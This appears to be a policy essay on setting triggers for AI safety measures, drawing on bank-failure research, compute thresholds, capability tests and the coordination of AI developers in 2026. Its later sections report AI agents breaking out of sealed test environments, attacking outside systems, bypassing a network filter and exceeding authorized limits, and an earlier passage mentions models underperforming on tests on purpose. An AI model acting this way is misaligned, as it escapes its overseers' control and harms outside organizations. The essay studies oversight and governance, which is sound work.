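The best-known evidence for simple triggers comes from banking. A bank fails when its losses exceed its capital, roughly the part of its funding that comes from its owners, so regulators require a minimum amount of capital. They can set that minimum using either of two ratios. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio does the same but counts safer assets for less. Suppose a bank has $3 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, half in government bonds with a weight of zero and half in mortgages with a weight of 50%. Its leverage ratio is 3%, but its risk-weighted ratio is 12%, because its weighted assets total only $25 billion.

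The weights make sense in principle, since a mortgage is riskier than a government bond. But they made the rules far more complicated once regulators let banks calculate risks with their own models. According to Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, the number of calculations a large bank needed rose within a generation from single figures to hundreds of thousands or more.

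In *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech on bank regulation, Haldane and Madouros (2012) compared risk-weighted capital ratios and leverage ratios as predictors of which of the world's largest banks would fail in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, the banks that later failed had about the same risk-weighted ratios as the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference significant at the 1% level. The simplest measure, the market value of a bank's shares relative to its unweighted assets, had about ten times the explanatory power of the most complex one.

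Aikman and colleagues later published a fuller analysis of 116 banks in 25 countries, nearly all those with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 of them had failed, counting those that survived only through heavy government support. The best cutoff for the leverage ratio was 4.15%. Flagging every bank below it would have caught 74% of the failures and wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best cutoff for the risk-weighted ratio gave a gap of about 22 points. UBS looked strong on a risk-weighted measure based on its share price, but its leverage ratio was only 1.7%, and the Swiss authorities had to rescue it.

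These figures make both ratios look more accurate than they are, because Aikman and colleagues chose each cutoff using the same banks they then scored. Even so, one healthy bank in three would have triggered a false alarm. Wachovia, an American bank that failed because of its subprime mortgages, would have passed with a leverage ratio of 5.6%.

#### Why ignoring information can help

Aikman and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula from statistics:

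prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error a method makes on average because it leaves something out. Variance is the error that comes from fitting a method to one sample when another sample would have given a different answer. A complex method has little bias, but when it has few cases to learn from, its variance can be so large that a simpler method does better.

Haldane and Madouros showed this with American banks. They fitted a model with five indicators of a bank's health to random samples of 100 banks and used it to predict failures among the rest. It did worse than any of the five indicators alone, and worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. When fitted to 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single indicator, the bank's holdings of cash and other liquid assets. In a simulated stock market, the model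 that had generated the prices needed about 400 years of daily data to predict better than a much simpler one.

AI developers have far less data than bank regulators did. They have no list of 42 catastrophes they could use to fit a formula with 40 inputs, so a detailed trigger would rest mostly on guesses. The lack of data also makes it hard to tell whether a given simple trigger is the right one.

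#### The criticism

The result does not hold for all banks. Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed, Haldane and Madouros found that the risk-weighted ratio was a statistically significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. They suggested that risk weights may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to measure. They also suggested that the leverage ratio may have become less useful as a predictor because American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which gave them a reason to hold riskier assets. Aikman and colleagues also found the leverage ratio less informative for the American banks in their sample. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* found that the leverage ratio did better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for small ones.

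In American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, a banking industry group reported a result that counts more strongly against the leverage ratio. Among 8,000 American banks, those with higher leverage ratios were more likely to fail. But the group compared both ratios at once, and if two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must hold riskier assets. The finding shows that risk weights contain useful information, not that a bank is safer with less capital. The group also represented banks that wanted a looser rule.

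The second explanation is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people have a reason to manipulate it. A bank that must hold the same capital against any asset has a reason to choose riskier assets with higher returns. Haldane and Madouros acknowledged this problem and recommended giving the two ratios equal standing. The damage may be modest in practice. According to Finadium's *Bank of England working paper*, British banks did not take on riskier assets after a leverage rule was introduced, and they slightly reduced their borrowing. Complicated measures can be manipulated too. Mariathasan and Merrouche, who studied 589 banks in 16 countries, argue that banks manipulated their risk weights.

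VoxEU's *Why supervisors should continue measuring financial risks* argues that capital requirements, like seawalls, protect better when they are higher but also cost more, so it makes sense to match them to the danger. At the conference where Haldane gave the speech, the central banker Erkki Liikanen asked whether simple rules were meant to replace risk weights or complement them. He added that using both would not be simple but could make sense (Kansas City Fed, *General Discussion*, 2012).

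### Computation as a bright line

The closest AI equivalent of a leverage ratio is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

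A developer can calculate how many operations a training run will use before it starts. Suppose it has 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take 100,000 chips, which would be hard to buy or power in secret. Outsiders who know roughly how many chips a developer ran, and for how long, can therefore estimate the total too. An error of a factor of two seldom matters when the model is far from the threshold. The trigger can also take effect before there is a dangerous model to steal.

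Computation, however, is only an input that makes dangerous abilities more likely, whereas the leverage ratio directly measures the cushion that protects a bank against losses. The link between computation and ability also weakens as training methods improve. If developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and will fall below the European threshold a year later. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it much of the large model's skill for a fraction of the computation.

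Reasoning at run time further weakens the link between training computation and danger. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and they can solve harder problems when they reason for longer. A user who lets a model reason for 100 times as long may get much more dangerous help from it, even though the amount of training computation is the same. California's law counts the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation customers use to run the model.

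The line also catches more harmless models over time. As chips get cheaper, more firms can afford 10²⁵ operations for products well behind the most capable. Lawmakers could lower the line to keep up with better methods, but that would catch even more harmless models. Raising it to spare those models would miss more of the dangerous ones that are trained efficiently, so no single number fixes both errors.

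Both laws allow for this. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds or change the threshold. California's law requires a state department to review its definitions every year. The European law combines a fixed threshold with case-by-case judgment, so most developers know whether the rules apply to them and disputes are confined to unusual models.

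### Testing for the danger itself

A capability test measures something much closer to the harm, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. It works however the developer trained the model, and it can account for reasoning the model does at run time. But its result is less certain than a count of operations.

Some of the uncertainty is due to chance. If the trigger is solving half of 100 tasks, a model that would solve 45% of such tasks in the long run still has about an 18% chance of reaching it. With 400 tasks, the chance falls to between 2% and 3%, but expert-written tasks in a field like virology are slow and expensive to produce.

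The score also depends on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task with a plain instruction and succeed with better tools, more attempts or a week of fine-tuning. A developer that wants a low score can stop early without necessarily being dishonest, because there is always something else to try. Critics can also say that the testers gave the model help that no real attacker would have. A developer could train the model to refuse anything that looks like a test question, even though a clever user could get the same help by asking differently. Some researchers also worry that a model might recognize a test and underperform on purpose.

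Retesting creates another loophole. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a test and its developer may try five times with small changes, it passes at least once 41% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. A shared rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts, count the worst result, and set a minimum for testers' tools and time. These additions make the trigger longer, but it is still a rule in Kaplow's sense because developers know it in advance.

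AI developers that test their own models are in much the same position as banks that calculated their own risk weights. Aikman and colleagues found that a simple floor under the results of the banks' risk models removed many of the worst errors. They also combined a few measures into a short sequence of yes-or-no questions. Their example flags a bank immediately if its leverage ratio is too low, and otherwise goes on to three more questions about its capital and funding. It caught 82% of the banks that failed, but it also flagged half of those that survived. A similar sequence predicted failures about as well as a statistical model that weighed the same measures together, and anyone can see why it flagged a bank.

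For AI, the sequence might have two steps. A developer whose training run exceeds a low limit on computation must test the model, and a model that reaches a set score must have particular safeguards. The computation limit is then only an easy way to decide whom to test, so a false alarm leads to a round of testing rather than a cancelled release. The limit can therefore be set low and lowered every year as methods improve. The Commission's power to designate models below the limit is still useful, because a dangerous model could otherwise escape testing.

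### Whose verdict counts?

Even a good test is sometimes wrong, so when six developers each run their own, it matters a lot whose result triggers the safety measure. Suppose all six have very similar models, and each developer's test gives a false alarm for 5% of safe models and misses 10% of dangerous ones. Suppose also that the developers' errors are independent, so one developer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

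If a single alarm stops everyone, a safe model goes ahead only when all six tests clear it. The chance that at least one gives a false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

If each developer may instead release on its own verdict, a dangerous model stays off the market only when all six recognize the danger. The chance that at least one misses it is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

A test that is right 90% of the time on dangerous models thus gives a group of six only slightly better than even odds of keeping such a model off the market. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, several agents want only what is best for everyone, and any of them can take a step that affects everyone. Each agent estimates the value of the step with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Even if the estimates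 are right on average, the step is taken whenever the highest one is positive, and the highest estimate tends to rise as the group grows.

If the step does harm equal to one standard deviation of the agents' errors, a single agent wrongly takes it 16% of the time. With four agents, at least one takes it about half the time. This happens even if no agent is selfish or biased. Developers that profit from a release have a reason to see their own models as safe, so these rates are probably too low for them.

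Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or so rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a step, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can. The party with the most pessimistic estimate can then stop the others from acting, so the group does too little.

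#### Voting and pooling

The developers could also agree on a number between the two extremes, so that this many alarms would stop the release for all of them. The table shows the outcome of each choice for the same tests.

| Alarms needed to stop the release | Safe model stopped | Dangerous model released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.6% |
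| 5 | under 0.001% | 11% |
| 6 | under 0.001% | 47% |

Requiring three alarms makes it rare either to release a dangerous model or to stop a safe one, without improving anyone's test. The best number of alarms depends on how bad each error is. If safe and dangerous models are equally common, requiring two alarms is better than requiring three once releasing a dangerous model is more than about 25 times as bad as stopping a safe one. Requiring one is better than requiring two only if it is more than about 4,300 times as bad. So even a developer that greatly fears a catastrophe has reason to require a second alarm before everyone stops.

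These results assume that the tests' errors are independent. If all six tests always missed the same dangerous models, 10% of dangerous models would get out no matter how many alarms the rule required.

Developers can do better by pooling what they know than by voting, because a vote doesn't show how worried each of them is. In Bostrom and colleagues' model with five agents and the same harmful step, someone goes ahead 58% of the time if each acts alone. A majority approves the step about 3% of the time, and the average of the five estimates favors it about 1% of the time. But pooling requires developers to show one another their test results, and details of how a model helped to design a weapon may be dangerous to share.

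Some remedies work without any communication. For example, each agent can require a larger margin of safety when more others could act. In one version of the model, where steps are as likely to be good as bad, two agents should each go ahead only if their estimate of a step's value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four agents only if it is at least 1. A developer could apply this shared rule on its own by holding back its model at a lower test score when more rivals could release a similar one. Even letting an arbitrary agent, such as the tallest, decide for everyone removes most of the loss, although nobody is likely to accept that rule.

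Scientists have jointly paused research over safety concerns at least once. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could decide together whether it was safe. The pause held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

#### When deferring to the group is wrong

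Bostrom and colleagues concede that some history counts against their advice. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that he leaked. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They reply that the successes may be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have been too deferential, which the curse partly corrected. Neither side has counted cases systematically. For AI releases, the argument from history is strongest where others can undo a mistake, and weak for a model whose weights anyone can download, because one developer's wrong decision to release it can't be reversed.

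A vote among developers also leaves out people with a stake in the result. The public has no vote, and neither does a company that decided not to build such models because it thought them too dangerous. Excluding such companies tilts the result towards release. The developers could partly correct for these omissions by giving votes to outside testers. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the opposite problem, where a party wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the outcome. They see a case for excluding that party, since it would influence a decision that binds only the others.

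## Have AI developers kept shared commitments when keeping them was costly?

Even a well-chosen trigger achieves nothing if developers drop the rule once following it requires a sacrifice. So far, AI developers have kept the easy parts of their shared promises, such as publishing a safety policy, more reliably than the parts that require them to give something up. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work for weeks at a time. But each acted alone, after its own models had broken into other organizations' computers, and no shared rule required either company to stop.

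### The promises of 2023 and 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to state what level of severe risk the company would consider intolerable, how it would measure that risk and how it would keep its models below the limit. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below the limit.

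This is an if-then commitment that leaves the most important parts to each company, which chooses its own limits, runs its own tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Nobody has the power to penalize a company that breaks its promise, so the commitments are a norm in Crawford and Ostrom's sense, which states what companies must do but sets no penalty for failing to do it. Companies may also change their approach later, as long as they explain the change in public.

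Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether the company is keeping its promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company that never reports reaching its limit may not have built anything dangerous, or it may have set the limit too high or tested too gently.

The most detailed compliance scores concern an earlier set of promises, which seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 and nine more joined over the following year. The wiki page *Lab Behavior & Industry* gives these averages:

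| Promise | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety research | 71% | 2 of 16 |
| Have people attack the model to find its faults | 62% | 3 of 16 |
| Watermark AI-generated content | 48% | 6 of 16 |
| Let outsiders report problems | 34% | 8 of 16 |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | 11 of 16 |

The first seven companies averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. These figures come from a second-hand summary, so they are best read as approximate.

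Cost may explain part of the pattern. Sharing research is cheap and good for a company's reputation, while protecting weights against a determined thief is expensive. But outsiders can score only what companies make public, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. Some of the 11 zeros may therefore belong to companies that do protect their weights but haven't published how.

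### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise on its own, pledging in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

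The exception covers the case in which a developer loses most by keeping its promise alone. In the assurance game from the first section, a developer that holds back its release while its rival goes ahead gets nothing. If the rival is also less careful, pausing may give that rival the lead without making the public any safer.

However, a promise to pause would be most valuable in a close race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows who is ahead, the leader takes the fewest precautions if a rival is close behind. If every developer adopted Anthropic's new wording, at most one could have a significant lead at any time, so at most one would pause, and none would in a close race.

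The episode also shows that a promise a company makes on its own does little to bind it. Anthropic could change the terms without anyone else's agreement, and it had no deposit to lose. It revised its policy openly, as the Seoul commitments required, which damages trust less than breaking a promise in secret. But a rival that had been waiting because it expected Anthropic to wait would have lost its reason to do so.

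In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A developer in an assurance game, where each does best by pausing if the others do, would want such a mechanism. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma might also call for one, even though it would do better by continuing while the others paused.

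### The statement and the pauses of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

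The signers did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause rather than an actual pause. Signing therefore required little sacrifice, and it did not bind the signers' employers.

Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because the signers acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. But companies would also be unable to slow down alone in an assurance game where none of them trusts the others, and in that case tools for verifying a slowdown could be enough without penalties.

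The companies gave up more by pausing that summer than by signing a commitment. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

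Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's models had also got into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

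OpenAI paused work again in September, suspending other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a network filter, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

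These cases are the best evidence that developers will give up time and revenue for safety. They also count against the claim that no company can afford to slow down alone, although a delay of a few weeks costs much less than a year-long delay.

The pauses are weaker evidence that developers would keep a shared commitment. Each company chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again, and the public knows about the pauses mainly from the companies. A company whose agents have just attacked somebody else's computers also has selfish reasons to stop. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A pause that reduces a company's legal risk is weak evidence that the company would pause when the danger falls on other people.

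On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI came closest here to following a rule fixed in advance, but the framework is its own document and it can rewrite it.

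### Is the evaluator pledge a case of "we will if you do"?

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-step plan. First, leading companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Next, with government help, the companies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. As Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes, Amodei ranked these international agreements by difficulty:

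1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Testing models for dangerous abilities before release.
3. A speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves.
4. A substantial slowdown of all AI development, or a pause.

Berkowitz (2026) recorded in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other companies reacted within hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI's successor SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed about ninety minutes later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay that evening. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match the offer of embedded evaluators.

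Anthropic and OpenAI both made their promises unconditionally. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was committing to the first step "unilaterally", so its promise of evaluators would have held even if no rival had followed. Altman also did not make OpenAI's promise depend on Anthropic's performance. The exchange resembled the opening of tit-for-tat, in which one player cooperates first and the other copies it. Neither company therefore has a stated right to withdraw if the other does less than it promised.

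Evaluators are a good subject for such an exchange because a company loses little by admitting them even if no other company does. It may worry about leaks, but it can still sell its models. The plan for a slowdown, however, depended on others. Amodei wanted the companies to coordinate, and said that US companies could not safely slow down by more than their lead over China.

#### What Anthropic installed

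A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how Anthropic's models are built.

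Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted. These terms took some bargaining, since Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published.

Other evaluators get less than METR, which is at the top of the three tiers CNA describes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the bottom. It reviews one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

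Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and an evaluator that hopes to sell more consulting has a reason to be lenient. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

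METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

The reason for the redactions is plausible, because rivals may race harder if they learn how far a developer has got, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, and METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR is at least allowed to tell readers how heavily its findings depended on redacted material.

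#### What OpenAI installed

OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

| Assessor | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of monitoring planned |
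| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its access to OpenAI as "scoped". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the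 conditions under which Transluce's staff will work.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the July attack until the company fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

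Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the program is welcome but does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different promise, the White House accord, without mentioning the September pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI than independent assessment.

OpenAI copied Anthropic's move only in part. The exchange still gave outside evaluators access to two rival companies within about two months, before any law required it. But both chief executives had used the phrase "employee-like access" without defining it. A rule listing the systems evaluators can read, the staff they can interview and the findings they can publish would have made partial copying easy to spot. METR proposed some of these terms the day before Anthropic's announcement, including private staff interviews,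 timely publication and openness about redactions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September at the White House, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the accord that OpenAI cited. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*.

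At first, the promises had no dates. On 3 December, officials and company representatives agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls that watch for models entering systems in unexpected ways |
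| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord a better shared rule than it was in September. All six companies face the same public deadlines, and outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor. The accord also covers companies that had made no promise about embedded evaluators.

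But all four steps cost little for companies of this size. None requires a company to hold back a model, whatever the auditor finds. The companies write their own minimum standards, so two of them could meet the January deadline with very different controls. Even if they all completed these steps on time, we would learn little about what they would do if safety required a long delay. Before the accord, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution made a similar criticism of embedded evaluators. She told the Los Angeles Times that outside auditing remains "company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish their measures.

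### A standards body of their own

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that could fill some of the gaps. In July, Hassabis proposed an American one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises US brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

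*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator. That effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from unnamed sources. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) relays their claims in detail.

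According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the three companies then went ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how companies should carry out promises they have already made. The phrase "employee-like access" needed this kind of clarification.

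In late September, the planners had not decided who would lead the body, who could join, or whether it would run its own tests. A federal center already tests frontier models, but some planners doubted it had enough resources. They did not expect Meta or most developers of open models to be assessed at first, although 李 reports that the standards might apply to them once their models became capable enough.

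The comparison with FINRA overstates how strong a standards body run by three companies would be. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and a federal regulator oversees it. A body that the companies run by themselves would be closer to the chemical industry's safety program that Askell and colleagues described than to the nuclear industry's inspection body, which is backed by a government regulator.

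### Why competition law matters

A standards body could also get its members into legal trouble, depending on what they agree to. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn the plainest cases, such as price fixing, without considering possible benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing their good and bad effects on competition.

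If one developer finds a trick that gets past its model's safeguards and warns five rivals, all six can fix the problem and still release whenever they like, so customers lose nothing. If the six instead agree to delay their next models by three months, customers have to use older models for those months, and no developer can win them over by releasing early. A cartel could sign the same agreement to protect its profits, and the effect on customers would be the same, even though the developers have better motives.

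Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, makes a similar distinction. In 2014, the US competition agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. That statement does not cover agreements about release dates, training investment or the pace of development. A company may slow development of its own models, but an agreement between companies to slow down could count as a restriction on output.

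Antitrust law affects the rules from the section on competing developers unequally. An if-then commitment that each company adopts independently carries little legal risk, though such promises are also the easiest to abandon. An assurance contract to pause carries much more risk because it binds competitors to one another. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that even OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it might become an illegal agreement once the rival accepted.

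#### Should developers get an exemption?

Amodei's plan included a government waiver from competition law. Felstead argues for some kind of legal protection. He says a coordinated pause may be the most useful safety measure available, and points out that fear of a lawsuit can deter companies even from cooperation that a court would allow. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, perhaps for this reason.

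One of his proposals would amend a law that treats joint research more leniently but excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could allow such restrictions if they addressed a specific danger, had a time limit and were open to review. The competition agencies could also restore the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in December 2024, or review particular proposals in advance.

Most enforcers who spoke in the autumn of 2026 saw no need for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and the department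 was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's job, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

Kanter's point is persuasive for joint testing and incident reports, but less reassuring for a coordinated pause, because people dispute whether a pause counts as legitimate safety work. Agency guidance would help only partly, because it would not bind state enforcers or private companies that sue.

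Antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. One noted a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, and cited a 1978 case in which engineers argued that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. At least one expert wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope".

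Developers can act on their own without resolving this dispute. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. A law requiring every developer to hold back a dangerous model would also avoid much of the problem, because companies could follow it without making an agreement with one another.

### Those who reject a slowdown

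The current US president, Donald Trump, does not want such a law. He vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and has said the country will not slow down. His administration has long favoured light regulation because it hopes to stay ahead of China.

It has nevertheless held up particular models. Nolan reported that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of another after officials examined it. The administration published few rules for making these decisions, so developers could not plan around them.

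Opponents of a slowdown most often cite China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who argued that a slowdown would let less scrupulous rivals catch up. Amodei accepts part of this argument, so he would have a slowdown among democracies last no longer than their lead. This limit is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly how long the lead is, and each side has a reason to misstate it. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told the Los Angeles Times that the necessary cooperation between countries is "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggested that governments instead hold AI companies responsible for the risks they create, or restrict the electricity and water available to data centers.

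Zuckerberg objects to coordination itself. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports Meta's position that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, without any public or private body in charge of them all. This position is consistent with signing the White House accord, under which each company sets up its own controls. Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

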